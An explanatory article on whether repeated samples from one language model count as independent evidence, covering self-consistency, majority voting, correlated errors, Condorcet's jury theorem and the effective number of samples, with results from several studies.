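# Repeated sampling from one language model as independent evidence

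## What does it mean to ask one model the same question many times?

A language model is a program that continues a text. It can give different answers to the same question because the software that runs it makes random choices as it generates text. Researchers and engineers therefore ask one model the same question ten, forty or a thousand times, compare the answers, and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. This is usually called repeated sampling, and each answer is a sample. But all the samples come from one model, with the same training and the same gaps, which raises the question of how much their agreement proves.

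### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) puts the size of that vocabulary at between 32,000 and 128,000 entries. At each step, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. The scores are converted to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service program receives the words "refund order please" and has four possible next tokens. Looking up the order has a score of 2.5, which gives it a probability of 0.637. The other probabilities are 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking for clarification and 0.019 for denying the request. The software picks one of the four at random in those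 proportions, so it denies the request in about one run in fifty. It then adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the process repeats until the answer ends. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A high temperature makes them more even, and a low one shifts more of the probability to the highest-scoring tokens.

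As Hydari and Iqbal explain, a model with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training) computes the same probabilities for the same text every time, at least under controlled conditions. The randomness comes from drawing an answer from those probabilities, and anyone who also fixes the starting state of the random-number generator can reproduce an answer word for word. Commercial services add some variation of their own, for instance through the way they batch requests. Apart from that, two samples on the same prompt differ only because of the random numbers used to draw them, and those numbers carry no information about the subject of the question. A lucky draw may still lead the model to better reasoning, so that the second sample gets right what the first got wrong, but that reasoning uses only what was already in the model or the prompt.

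Early draws affect later ones, so two samples can soon read quite differently. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible texts of just twenty tokens, but many texts end in the same final answer. The probability that the model answers 18 to this prompt under these settings is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in "18". The model's *answer distribution* for the question is the full list of such probabilities, one for each possible final answer. There are too many texts to compute these sums directly, so people estimate the distribution by sampling from it.

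Take a school word problem about selling eggs, like the one that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, use as an illustration. The right answer is $18. Ten samples (invented here for the example) might come back as follows:

18, 18, 26, 18, 18, 14, 18, 26, 18, 18

Seven of the ten answers are 18, so the *agreement rate* is 70%. The model's true probability of answering 18 could easily be 0.6 or 0.8, and a few hundred more samples would give a much closer estimate. The answer with the highest probability is the *modal answer*, here presumably 18. With more samples, the share of each answer approaches the model's probability of giving it, and this would be the same if the right answer were 26.

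Repeated sampling has three main uses. Majority voting returns the most frequent answer among the samples, even if fewer than half of them gave it. Self-consistency, introduced by Wang and colleagues, has the model write out its reasoning in each sample and takes the vote over the final answers only. Many detectors of hallucinations (plausible falsehoods produced by the model) draw several samples and flag the question if the answers vary.

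All of these rely on an assumption about mistakes. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that sound chains of reasoning tend to reach the same final answer, while faulty chains are less likely to agree on the same wrong one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that incorrect reasoning paths are likely to "be diverse and lead to random errors". This is plausible for arithmetic slips, which can happen in many ways, and self-consistency did raise average accuracy for each of the four kinds of model that Wang and colleagues tried. They also compare it to the way people grow more confident in an answer after reaching it by several ways of thinking. That comparison needs some care, because the different chains of reasoning may all rely on the same false belief about the problem. An ordinary ensemble combines separately trained models, whereas self-consistency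 is, in their phrase, a "self-ensemble" on top of a single model.

### When a second report counts as evidence

Suppose someone reads in the morning paper that a bridge has closed and wants to check. He could call a friend who lives beside it, whose answer would be useful because the friend would very probably tell him if the bridge were open. Buying another copy of the same paper would not help, because it would report the closure even if the bridge were open.

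The newspaper comparison comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 265, a speaker is unsure whether he remembers a train's departure time, so he checks by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that the mental image cannot confirm the first memory unless the image itself can be tested for correctness. He writes that "justification consists in appealing to something independent", and compares consulting one's own memory twice to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Wittgenstein is arguing here against the idea of a private language, one that only its speaker could understand, but his point about checking does not depend on whether that argument succeeds.

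A second report is independent evidence to the extent that it is more likely to differ from the first when the first is wrong than when it is right. A rival newspaper with its own reporter at the bridge easily meets this condition. A rival that copied the story from the news agency that also supplied the first paper hardly meets it at all. A coin toss could also contradict the first report, but it provides no evidence, because the coin lands heads just as often when the bridge is open as when it is closed.

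On some questions, asking a model several times can reveal errors that a single answer would hide. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A reader who saw only the first date might have accepted it. Seeing all three shows, without any outside check, that at least two are wrong. Agreement wouldn't have proved the answer right, because three matching dates could come from a model that has learned the correct date or from one that repeatedly gives the same wrong date.

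### Independent draws, but not independent witnesses

Much of the confusion about repeated sampling comes from the word "independent", which people use for two different properties.

Samples are independent *draws*, given the model and the prompt. Someone who already knew the full distribution of answers would learn nothing about the second sample from the first, just as one roll of a die doesn't help predict the next. Ordinary sampling works this way because each run uses fresh random numbers.

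A model's samples all come from the same weights and prompt, so they are not independent in the way that witnesses with their own access to the facts would be. In practice, nobody knows the model's answer distribution, or knows beforehand whether the model is reliable on the question. Someone who learns that the first sample was wrong has learned something about the model on this question and should now expect the second to be wrong as well.

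Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both properties on the same data. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, and recorded how many orders of magnitude each answer was off. Within single questions, a sample above the model's average for that question did not make the next sample likely to be high too. The correlations lay between −0.010 and +0.032, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across questions, they compared errors relative to the true value, and the correlation between two samples from the same model on the same question was 0.906. The draws were independent, but they shared so much of their error that several samples gave little more evidence about the true value than one.

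Averaging thirty samples reduced the error of a single answer by a median of only 1.7% across the models, and by 5.4% in the best case. If the samples had not tended to err in the same direction on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

These figures may not hold for other models or questions. The models were fairly small (3 to 72 billion parameters) and had their thinking modes switched off, and the questions were hard enough that a single answer was off by a factor of more than 100 between 30% and 63% of the time. The correlation also depends on the questions as much as on the models. On a set of fifteen guessing questions, it was 0.733. Mistakes in the answer key would raise it too, but Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for those and concluded that they were not the main source of the correlation.

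Fortuna and Bertalanič's data show why the definition needs the words "and the prompt". Some models had received different versions of the prompt in different runs. When Fortuna and Bertalanič ignored this and compared each sample with the question's overall average, samples from the same run appeared to depend on each other, with a correlation of up to 0.65 in one model. The correlation arose because those samples shared a prompt wording that shifted them all in the same direction, not because any sample had influenced another.

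### Random error and systematic error

In the bridge example, suppose the newspaper reports that the bridge will stay shut for 18 days, but a smudge in one copy makes the figure look like 13. A second and third copy would show what the newspaper printed. But if the reporter misheard the engineer, every copy has the same mistake, and reading more of them won't correct it.

The smudge is a *random error* because it varies from copy to copy, and the mishearing is a *systematic error* because it is the same in every copy. Fortuna and Bertalanič divide each model's errors into these two kinds. The error in any one answer is the model's average error on that question plus a random deviation specific to that answer. Averaging many answers shrinks the random part, because answers that are too high offset answers that are too low, but it leaves the systematic part unchanged. Taking the median doesn't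 remove the systematic part either, because a shift shared by all the answers shifts their median by the same amount.

Answers that are names or choices can't be averaged, so voting takes the place of averaging. In the egg problem, the two 26s and the one 14 look like random errors, and the vote discards them. This works because the most frequent answer happens to be correct.

A single question can show both kinds of error. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten independent trials, the model returned "2" or "3" every time. The variation between 2 and 3 is random error, and more samples would show which the model returns more often. All ten answers are too high, which is systematic error. A vote over those trials must therefore return a wrong number, and nobody could tell from the samples alone that the right answer was missing.

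If the random part of a model's error is also small, its samples will mostly agree even when they are wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 99 trivia questions, then drew three more answers to each. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer. The same happened on two of the eight questions Claude Sonnet 5 got wrong. I would not infer a rate from such small numbers. Agreement between samples was still informative. When answers were ranked by how many extra samples supported them, a right answer ranked above a wrong one about 77% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 79% for Claude Sonnet 5 (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. This is what one would expect if some errors were random and others systematic. Extra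 samples would expose many of the random errors, but would repeat the systematic ones as consistently as right answers.

Whether an error is systematic depends on what stays fixed. If a reporter mishears a quote, the error appears in every copy of that newspaper, but comparing it with nine other newspapers that sent their own reporters would expose the mistake. Similarly, an error that appears in every sample from one prompt may or may not disappear with a different wording or a different model. Drawing more samples from the same prompt can't show which, because repeated sampling changes neither the prompt nor the model.

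## How much does each further agreeing sample prove?

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out how the chance that a jury's majority chooses the correct one of two verdicts depends on the number of jurors. His result is the best-known argument for trusting a majority, but it does not justify voting over a model's samples because it rests on an assumption that the samples do not meet.

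### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of the theorem, which rests on two assumptions. The first is that each voter has the same probability p of being right, with p greater than one half. The second is that voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one was right does not change the chance that the next one is. The probability of a correct majority then rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and it approaches 1.

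Suppose an odd number of people have voted and two more join them. They can change the result only if the margin was a single vote. In that case, they correct a wrong majority if both are right and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. If each voter is right with probability p, corrections are p/(1−p) times as common as reversals of a correct majority, or 2.8 times for voters who are right 74% of the time. Three such voters produce a correct majority 83% of the time, and eleven do so about 96% of the time. Even voters who are only slightly better than chance become reliable in large enough numbers. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives a probability of about 0.99999999987 that the majority is right among 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time.

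If p is below one half, the spoilings outnumber the rescues, and every added pair makes the majority worse.

### Voters who share their evidence

Voters who never talk to each other can still be dependent. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The government keeps the advisers apart, but they all read the same published figures. If those figures misleadingly point to healthy growth, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. One wrong forecast therefore makes it more likely that the figures are misleading, and so more likely that the other forecasts are wrong too.

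Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that voters in many expert panels, and arguably in all courtroom cases, depend on one shared body of evidence. This is the closest human parallel to repeated sampling, where the shared evidence is the weights and the prompt.

In the 1990s, Krishna Ladha proved several versions of the theorem for correlated voters. In one, the chance of a correct majority still approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that the average correlation is small enough. In another, which fits repeated sampling better, the voters are interchangeable, and the majority is right more often than a single voter under certain conditions on how often voters are right. Dietrich and Spiekermann generalised that result, showing that larger groups are still more reliable if high accuracy is more common than correspondingly low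 accuracy. But as the group grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the share of easy questions, those on which a voter is right more than half the time. If 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are difficult, it approaches 0.8.

Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be independent and right more than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann recover independence by holding fixed the question and everything else that the voters share, so that any remaining variation is private to each voter. But a voter who is usually right may be usually wrong on that particular question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A language model may likewise be right 74% of the time across many questions but only 10% of the time on one of them. Its samples are independent only when the question is fixed, so the theorem has to be applied using the 10% figure.

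### Coins with a hidden success rate

Statisticians call a set of results exchangeable if its probability depends only on the number of successes, not their order. Samples on a randomly chosen question are exchangeable, since nothing distinguishes the first from the tenth. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti proved that an exchangeable sequence that could go on forever behaves as if someone had picked a coin with an unknown success rate and then flipped it repeatedly. The flips are correlated only because the rate is unknown.

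For a language model, the hidden rate is the probability that a sample gives the right answer to the question. Choosing a question at random is like picking the coin, and drawing samples is like flipping it. One sample helps predict another only by giving some information about which coin was picked.

### Ten samples that agree

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions of two kinds. On 80% of them, each sample is right with probability 0.9. On the other 20%, perhaps because the model has learned a common misconception, each sample is right with probability 0.1. The user can't tell which kind of question she is asking. A single sample is right with probability

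0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

She draws ten samples, and all ten agree. The odds that they are right equal the chance of ten right answers divided by the chance of ten wrong ones. If she treats the samples as independent witnesses who are each right 74% of the time, she gets

0.74^10 / 0.26^10 ≈ 35,000 to 1.

This is a serious mistake, because all ten samples answer the same question. The correct calculation keeps the two kinds of question apart:

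- ten right answers: 0.8 × 0.9^10 + 0.2 × 0.1^10 ≈ 0.279
- ten wrong answers: 0.8 × 0.1^10 + 0.2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.070

The odds that the agreed answer is right are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, up from 2.8 to 1 with a single sample.

| Agreeing samples | Odds if they were independent witnesses | True odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 8.1 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 23 to 1 | 3.98 to 1 |
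| 5 | 187 to 1 | just under 4 to 1 |
| 10 | 35,000 to 1 | just under 4 to 1 |

The second agreeing sample multiplies the odds by 1.34 and the third by only 1.04, whereas an independent witness would multiply them by 2.85 every time. The first few samples help to rule out a random slip, such as a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. After that, the only doubt is whether the question is one of the 20% on which the model has the misconception. More agreement can't settle that, because ten samples all agree on about 35% of questions whether the model is reliable on them or has the misconception.

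With enough questions, the user could notice that her calculation was wrong even without an answer key. Ten independent samples, each with 74% accuracy, would all agree on about 5% of questions, but these samples all agree on 35%. The difference would show her that the samples are correlated, though not which of the unanimous answers are wrong.

The limit of 4 to 1 comes from the numbers in this example, and other models with the same average accuracy can have a very different one. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who are right with probability 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.49 on the other half. Their average accuracy is also 74%. Yet if ten of them agree, the odds that they are right are about 760 to 1, because on the difficult problems they split almost evenly and ten of them hardly ever agree. (A majority vote among a very large number of these voters would nevertheless be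 right only half the time, since on every difficult problem the wrong answer has a slight lead.)

How much a further agreeing sample proves depends on how consistently the model repeats its wrong answers. The sample adds evidence as long as right answers repeat more reliably than wrong ones. If a model gets some yes/no questions right in every sample and others wrong in every sample, the odds that a repeated answer is right level off at the ratio of always-right to always-wrong questions, which can't be calculated from average accuracy alone.

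### The effective number of samples

Survey statisticians face a similar problem. People from one household tend to resemble each other, so interviewing five of them gives less information about a country than interviewing five strangers. Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965) has a correction for this, and Bay and Yearick's *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies it to language models, treating each question as a household and the samples as its members.

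Score each sample 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let θ be the model's success rate on a question and s the average of θ over all questions. For a question chosen at random, the variance of one score is s(1−s). Two samples on the same question have only θ in common, so their covariance is the variance of θ. Their correlation is therefore

ρ = Var(θ) / [s(1−s)].

The correlation between whether two samples on the same question are correct is 0 if every question has the same success rate, and 1 if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. It can't be negative, because it is proportional to the variance in success rates across questions.

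Now add up n scores. The variance of the total consists of n variances and n(n−1) covariances:

Var(total) = n·s(1−s) + n(n−1)·ρ·s(1−s) = n·s(1−s)·[1 + (n−1)ρ].

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right answers, s(1−s)·[1 + (n−1)ρ]/n. With m fully independent samples, it would be s(1−s)/m. The n correlated samples are thus worth as much as

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the *effective number of samples*. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

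In the example with two kinds of question, the variance of θ is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.1² − 0.74² = 0.1024, and s(1−s) is 0.1924. So ρ is about 0.53, and the ceiling is about 1.9 independent samples. Ten samples are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.86.

These numbers describe how well samples estimate the model's *average accuracy over all questions*. Suppose that average is 74%, and someone tries to estimate it by sampling a single question repeatedly. The share of right answers will settle near 90% or near 10%, depending on the question. However many samples she draws, the standard deviation of her estimate around the true average never falls below 32 percentage points. Asking ten different questions once each reduces it to 14.

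The effective number of samples does not determine which answer a vote picks. If the proportions in the example were reversed, so that the model had a success rate of 0.9 on 20% of the questions and 0.1 on 80%, ρ and the ceiling it sets would stay the same, but a vote over many samples would be right on 20% of the questions instead of 80%. The effective number also can't be used as a count of independent witnesses. Putting 1.9 witnesses into the earlier calculation gives odds of about 7 to 1, but the true limit is 4 to 1.

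### Why the correlation is both large and almost zero

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from logs that other researchers had released, with 10,000 samples per problem from two of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the correlation was 0.47 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.41 for the 70-billion-parameter model. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it was 0.48 and 0.61, respectively. The ceilings lie between 1.6 and 2.5, so for estimating a model's average score, 10,000 samples on one problem are worth about two independent ones. With ρ around 0.5, treating 256 samples of each problem as independent makes a benchmark result's margin of error about eleven times too small. Adding problems would improve the estimate much more than adding samples per problem.

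Bay and Yearick also measured how much the success rate on a fixed problem changes from one run to the next. They used a log of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, answering 500 MATH problems in five separate sessions of 256 samples each. After they allowed for chance variation within each session, the correlation was about 0.0007.

The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. For example, a bag holds five coins, four that land heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and flips it twice. If the first flip is heads, the coin is probably one of the four, and the chance of heads on the second flip is 88%. If the first flip is tails, that chance is 35%, so the flips are strongly correlated. But if she knows before flipping that the coin is one of the four, the chance of heads on the second flip is 90% whatever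 happened on the first, and the correlation is zero.

The correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 compare samples across questions of varying difficulty, so they describe flips of a coin of unknown bias, whereas the correlation of 0.0007 describes flips of a coin whose bias is known. Bay and Yearick checked that the two were consistent using the log with five sessions, which contains both. In that log, the correlation between questions was 0.402. Combining it with the run-to-run figure predicts a total correlation of 0.402, and the measured total was 0.401.

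A figure as low as 0.0007 confirms that the draws are independent, but it is no evidence that the answers are right, since a model that gave the same wrong answer in every sample would also show no change from run to run. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured a correlation of 0.906 across their estimation questions, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 1.1 independent samples.

These correlations depend on both the benchmark and the model. The Llama models are small and old by current standards, so the range of 0.41 to 0.61 may not hold for the systems people use today.

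### Asking a person twice

In a comparable 2008 experiment on people, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked participants to estimate quantities, then asked them without warning to estimate the same quantities again. The average of a person's two estimates was more accurate than either one alone. Averaging in an immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the gain from averaging with another person's guess. When the second guess came three weeks later, it gave about a third.

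*The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) describes one explanation of second guesses that closely resembles sampling from a language model. In this account, a person draws both guesses from the same internal distribution of possible guesses, so averaging them reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

The effect seems robust, but the benefit of waiting is less certain. Sara Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Flemish psychology students, and Zwaan (2014) summarises the results on his blog. Averaging again improved on the first guess, both immediately and after a delay, but the gain was not significantly larger after the delay.

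In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to make people's second guesses differ more from their first. They told participants to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to estimate again. According to Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think*, this achieved about half the gain of averaging with a second person, while simply asking again did little. Their later summary, *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (2014), limits the benefit to "nonredundant" estimates.

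The largest comparison, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), found that repeated estimates from one person improved accuracy, and more so when time had passed between them. But the average of many estimates from the same person was hardly ever better than the average of two estimates from different people.

The formula for correlated samples would predict a ceiling this low. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* models the squared error of the average of one person's t estimates as a/t + b. The first term shrinks as the person makes more estimates, while b is the shared error that remains. In the variance formula above, the share 1−ρ likewise shrinks as samples accumulate, while the share ρ remains.

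Waiting between guesses can help a person, who after three weeks may have forgotten her first guess and may remember different facts. Spreading samples over time gains nothing for a model with fixed weights, because its answer distribution for the same prompt stays the same.

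## What answer does a majority vote over samples settle on?

With enough samples, a majority vote returns the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. On a yes/no question, the right answer wins only if the model gives it more than half the time. When many answers are possible, a right answer with a probability of 20% can win if every wrong answer is less likely, and one with a probability of 40% can lose if a wrong answer is more likely.

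### The self-consistency procedure

Self-consistency, as Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022, has three steps.

1. Write a prompt with a few worked examples that spell out their reasoning, followed by the new question. For arithmetic, they used eight examples.
2. Draw many samples. They drew 40 per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample, ignore the reasoning that led to it, and return the answer that occurs most often.

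A majority vote returns the answer that appears most often among the extracted answers a₁, …, aₘ. This is the answer a with the largest count Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise.

The third step needs answers that a program can compare. Numbers and option letters are easy to compare, but even in mathematics two correct answers can look different. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* gives the example of 1/√3 and √3/3, which are equal. If a program counted them separately, a right answer with 40% of the samples could be split into two groups of 20% and lose to a wrong answer with 30%. Hugging Face therefore converted every answer to a standard form before counting.

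Wang and colleagues compared the vote with a single answer built by taking the most probable token at each step. On GSM8K, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% and of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. These results are now dated. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) left GSM8K out of their experiments because it was too easy for the models they tested, none of which had more than 32 billion parameters.

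Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to samples to which the model assigned a higher probability. With these probabilities adjusted for length, PaLM-540B scored 74.1%, about the same as with a plain count. The model assigned nearly the same adjusted probability to all its samples, so the weights hardly differed.

### Why the vote converges to the modal answer

This short proof follows the one Komiyama and colleagues give. With the question, prompt and sampling settings fixed, let p₁ be the probability of the modal answer and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The proof requires the gap Δ = p₁ − p₂ to be greater than zero.

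As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of them approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given answer's share differs from that probability by ε or more after n samples is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

*Step 2.* If every share is off by less than Δ/2, the modal answer wins. Its share is above p₁ − Δ/2, which equals p₂ + Δ/2, and every other answer's share is below that.

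*Step 3.* With ε = Δ/2 and s possible answers, the inequality implies that the chance of at least one share being off by Δ/2 or more is at most 2s·e^(−nΔ²/2). This bound goes to zero as n grows, so the probability that the vote returns the modal answer approaches 1.

The proof does not depend on which answer is true. A majority vote estimates which answer the model is most likely to give, and more samples improve only that estimate. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, gave this as the likely reason that accuracy soon stopped improving as samples were added. Voting over 16 samples on GSM8K, or 64 on the harder MATH problems, reached 97% of the accuracy achieved with a large number of samples.

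The number of samples a vote needs to settle depends on the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, about 130 samples are enough for the vote to return the more likely answer 99% of the time. If the split is 51 to 49, it takes about 13,500.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and each of forty different wrong answers 2% of the time. Among 100 samples, the right answer should appear about twenty times and each wrong answer about twice, so the right answer should win the vote even though about 80% of the samples are wrong.

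*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) has an inequality that shows how safe this lead is. If the right answer has probability p and a particular wrong answer has a lower probability q, the chance that the wrong one draws level or pulls ahead after n samples is at most

e^(−n(√p − √q)²).

Suppose each sample gives the right answer with probability p = 0.20 and each of forty wrong answers with probability q = 0.02. With n = 100 independent samples, the probability that a particular wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the right one is less than 0.0001, so the probability that any of the forty does is less than 0.004. The vote is therefore right more than 99% of the time, although a single sample is right only 20% of the time.

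Now suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the remaining 25% spread thinly over other values. A single sample is more accurate than before, but 100 samples should contain about 30 right answers and 45 copies of the same error. The same inequality, applied in the other direction, limits the chance of a correct vote to at most 22% after 100 samples and about 1% after 300, compared with 30% for a single sample.

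The agreement rate settles near 20% on the question that the vote gets right and near 45% on the question that it gets wrong, so someone who took higher agreement as a sign of correctness would trust the wrong answer.

The outcome of the vote depends on whether the right answer is more probable than the most common wrong answer. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) measure a question's difficulty as the probability of the most common wrong answer minus that of the right answer. This difference is −0.18 in the first case above and +0.15 in the second. Whenever it is positive, the vote will be wrong given enough samples. They found a real example in AVeriTeC, a set of fact-checking questions with four possible verdicts. On one claim, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time.

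### The limit over a whole benchmark

As samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer to each question, so its accuracy on that question approaches 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Its accuracy over a whole benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Inference Scaling Laws*. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in it, so the most probable answer may differ from the answer in the model's single most probable text. This is one reason a vote can beat that text.

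For a fixed set of questions, Wu and colleagues showed that the expected distance from the limit shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* finds that the error over a dataset follows a power law, which is a much slower decline. The difference probably arises because a large and varied dataset will contain questions whose top two answers are nearly tied, and the vote needs many more samples to settle on these questions than on the rest.

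Komiyama and colleagues estimated the limit of majority-vote accuracy, as the number of samples grows, for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. A single random answer was right 76.3% of the time, a vote among five was right 85.4% of the time, and the limit was 90.0%. On the remaining tenth of the problems, the model's most common answer was wrong, so more samples would not have corrected it.

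Bay and Yearick call the limit the "modal ceiling" and describe it as hard. That is right for very large numbers of samples, but accuracy can exceed the limit with only a few.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Suppose a model answers a benchmark of yes/no questions, and each sample is right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half. As the number of samples grows, the majority vote settles on the right answer for the first half and the wrong answer for the second, so its accuracy approaches 50%, compared with 65% for a single sample.

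| Samples | Accuracy on the 0.9 questions | Accuracy on the 0.4 questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 11 | nearly 1 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 101 | nearly 1 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Going from one sample to three raises accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the easy questions and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones, so overall accuracy goes up. The next two samples add 1.9 points on the easy questions and subtract 3.5 on the hard ones. By then the vote is right on almost all the easy questions, so there is little left to gain. On the hard questions, the right answer still wins by luck about a third of the time, and each further pair of samples makes that less likely.

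Chen and colleagues found this rise and fall in accuracy when they asked GPT-3.5 the 500 questions in AVeriTeC and increased the number of samples from 2 to 1,000. When they separated the questions by difficulty, the vote kept improving on the easy ones and kept getting worse on the hard ones. They also derived a formula for the best number of samples on a benchmark with two kinds of yes/no question. For the example in the table, it gives 2.8, or three in practice.

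Accuracy can also fall first and rise later as the number of samples grows. Chen and colleagues saw this in simulations where the model was right 65% of the time on easy questions and 10% on hard ones. The vote soon stops being right by chance on the hard questions, but it takes many samples to become reliably right on the easy ones.

Overall accuracy seems to fall only in exceptional cases. Komiyama and colleagues, who tested eleven more recent models on mathematics and science problems, write that voting generally improves with more samples and cite Chen and colleagues for the exceptions. But voting can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting raised the average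 accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

These results are consistent because voting can raise accuracy on one question by more than it can lower it on another. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points, because the right answer must have a probability below 50% if the modal answer is wrong. On a four-option question, voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points, because the right answer can be modal with a probability only just above 25%. Bahuguna reports extremes close to these bounds, with largest losses of 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and largest gains of 66 and 70 respectively. Bahuguna counts any drop, however small, so the share of questions that got worse overstates the damage. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM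 Self-Consistency* (2026) found a similar split by difficulty, with voting helping on easy questions and being neutral or harmful on hard ones.

### Coverage and selection

A set of samples can contain the right answer even when the majority vote is wrong. *Coverage* is the share of problems on which at least one sample is correct. Selection is the separate task of choosing which answer to return, for example by majority vote.

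If the model gives the right answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples is right, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the earlier case, where the right answer had probability 30% and a wrong one 45%, ten samples include the right answer 97% of the time. As the number of samples grows, coverage on that question approaches 1 and the accuracy of the vote approaches 0.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage in *Large Language Monkeys* by drawing 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models, using 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. Bay and Yearick calculated their correlations from the logs of these samples and also used the logs to compare coverage with voting on GSM8K. They made the same comparison with the Llama-3.2-1B log released by Hugging Face.

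| Model and problems | Samples per problem | One sample | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Llama-3-8B produced the right answer at least once on essentially every GSM8K problem, but the majority vote was wrong on about one in eight. The gap was much larger on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the same model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Brown and colleagues tried to select the right answers by voting and with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. On most of the newly covered problems, right answers were very rare, and a few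 among thousands of samples don't change which answer is most frequent.

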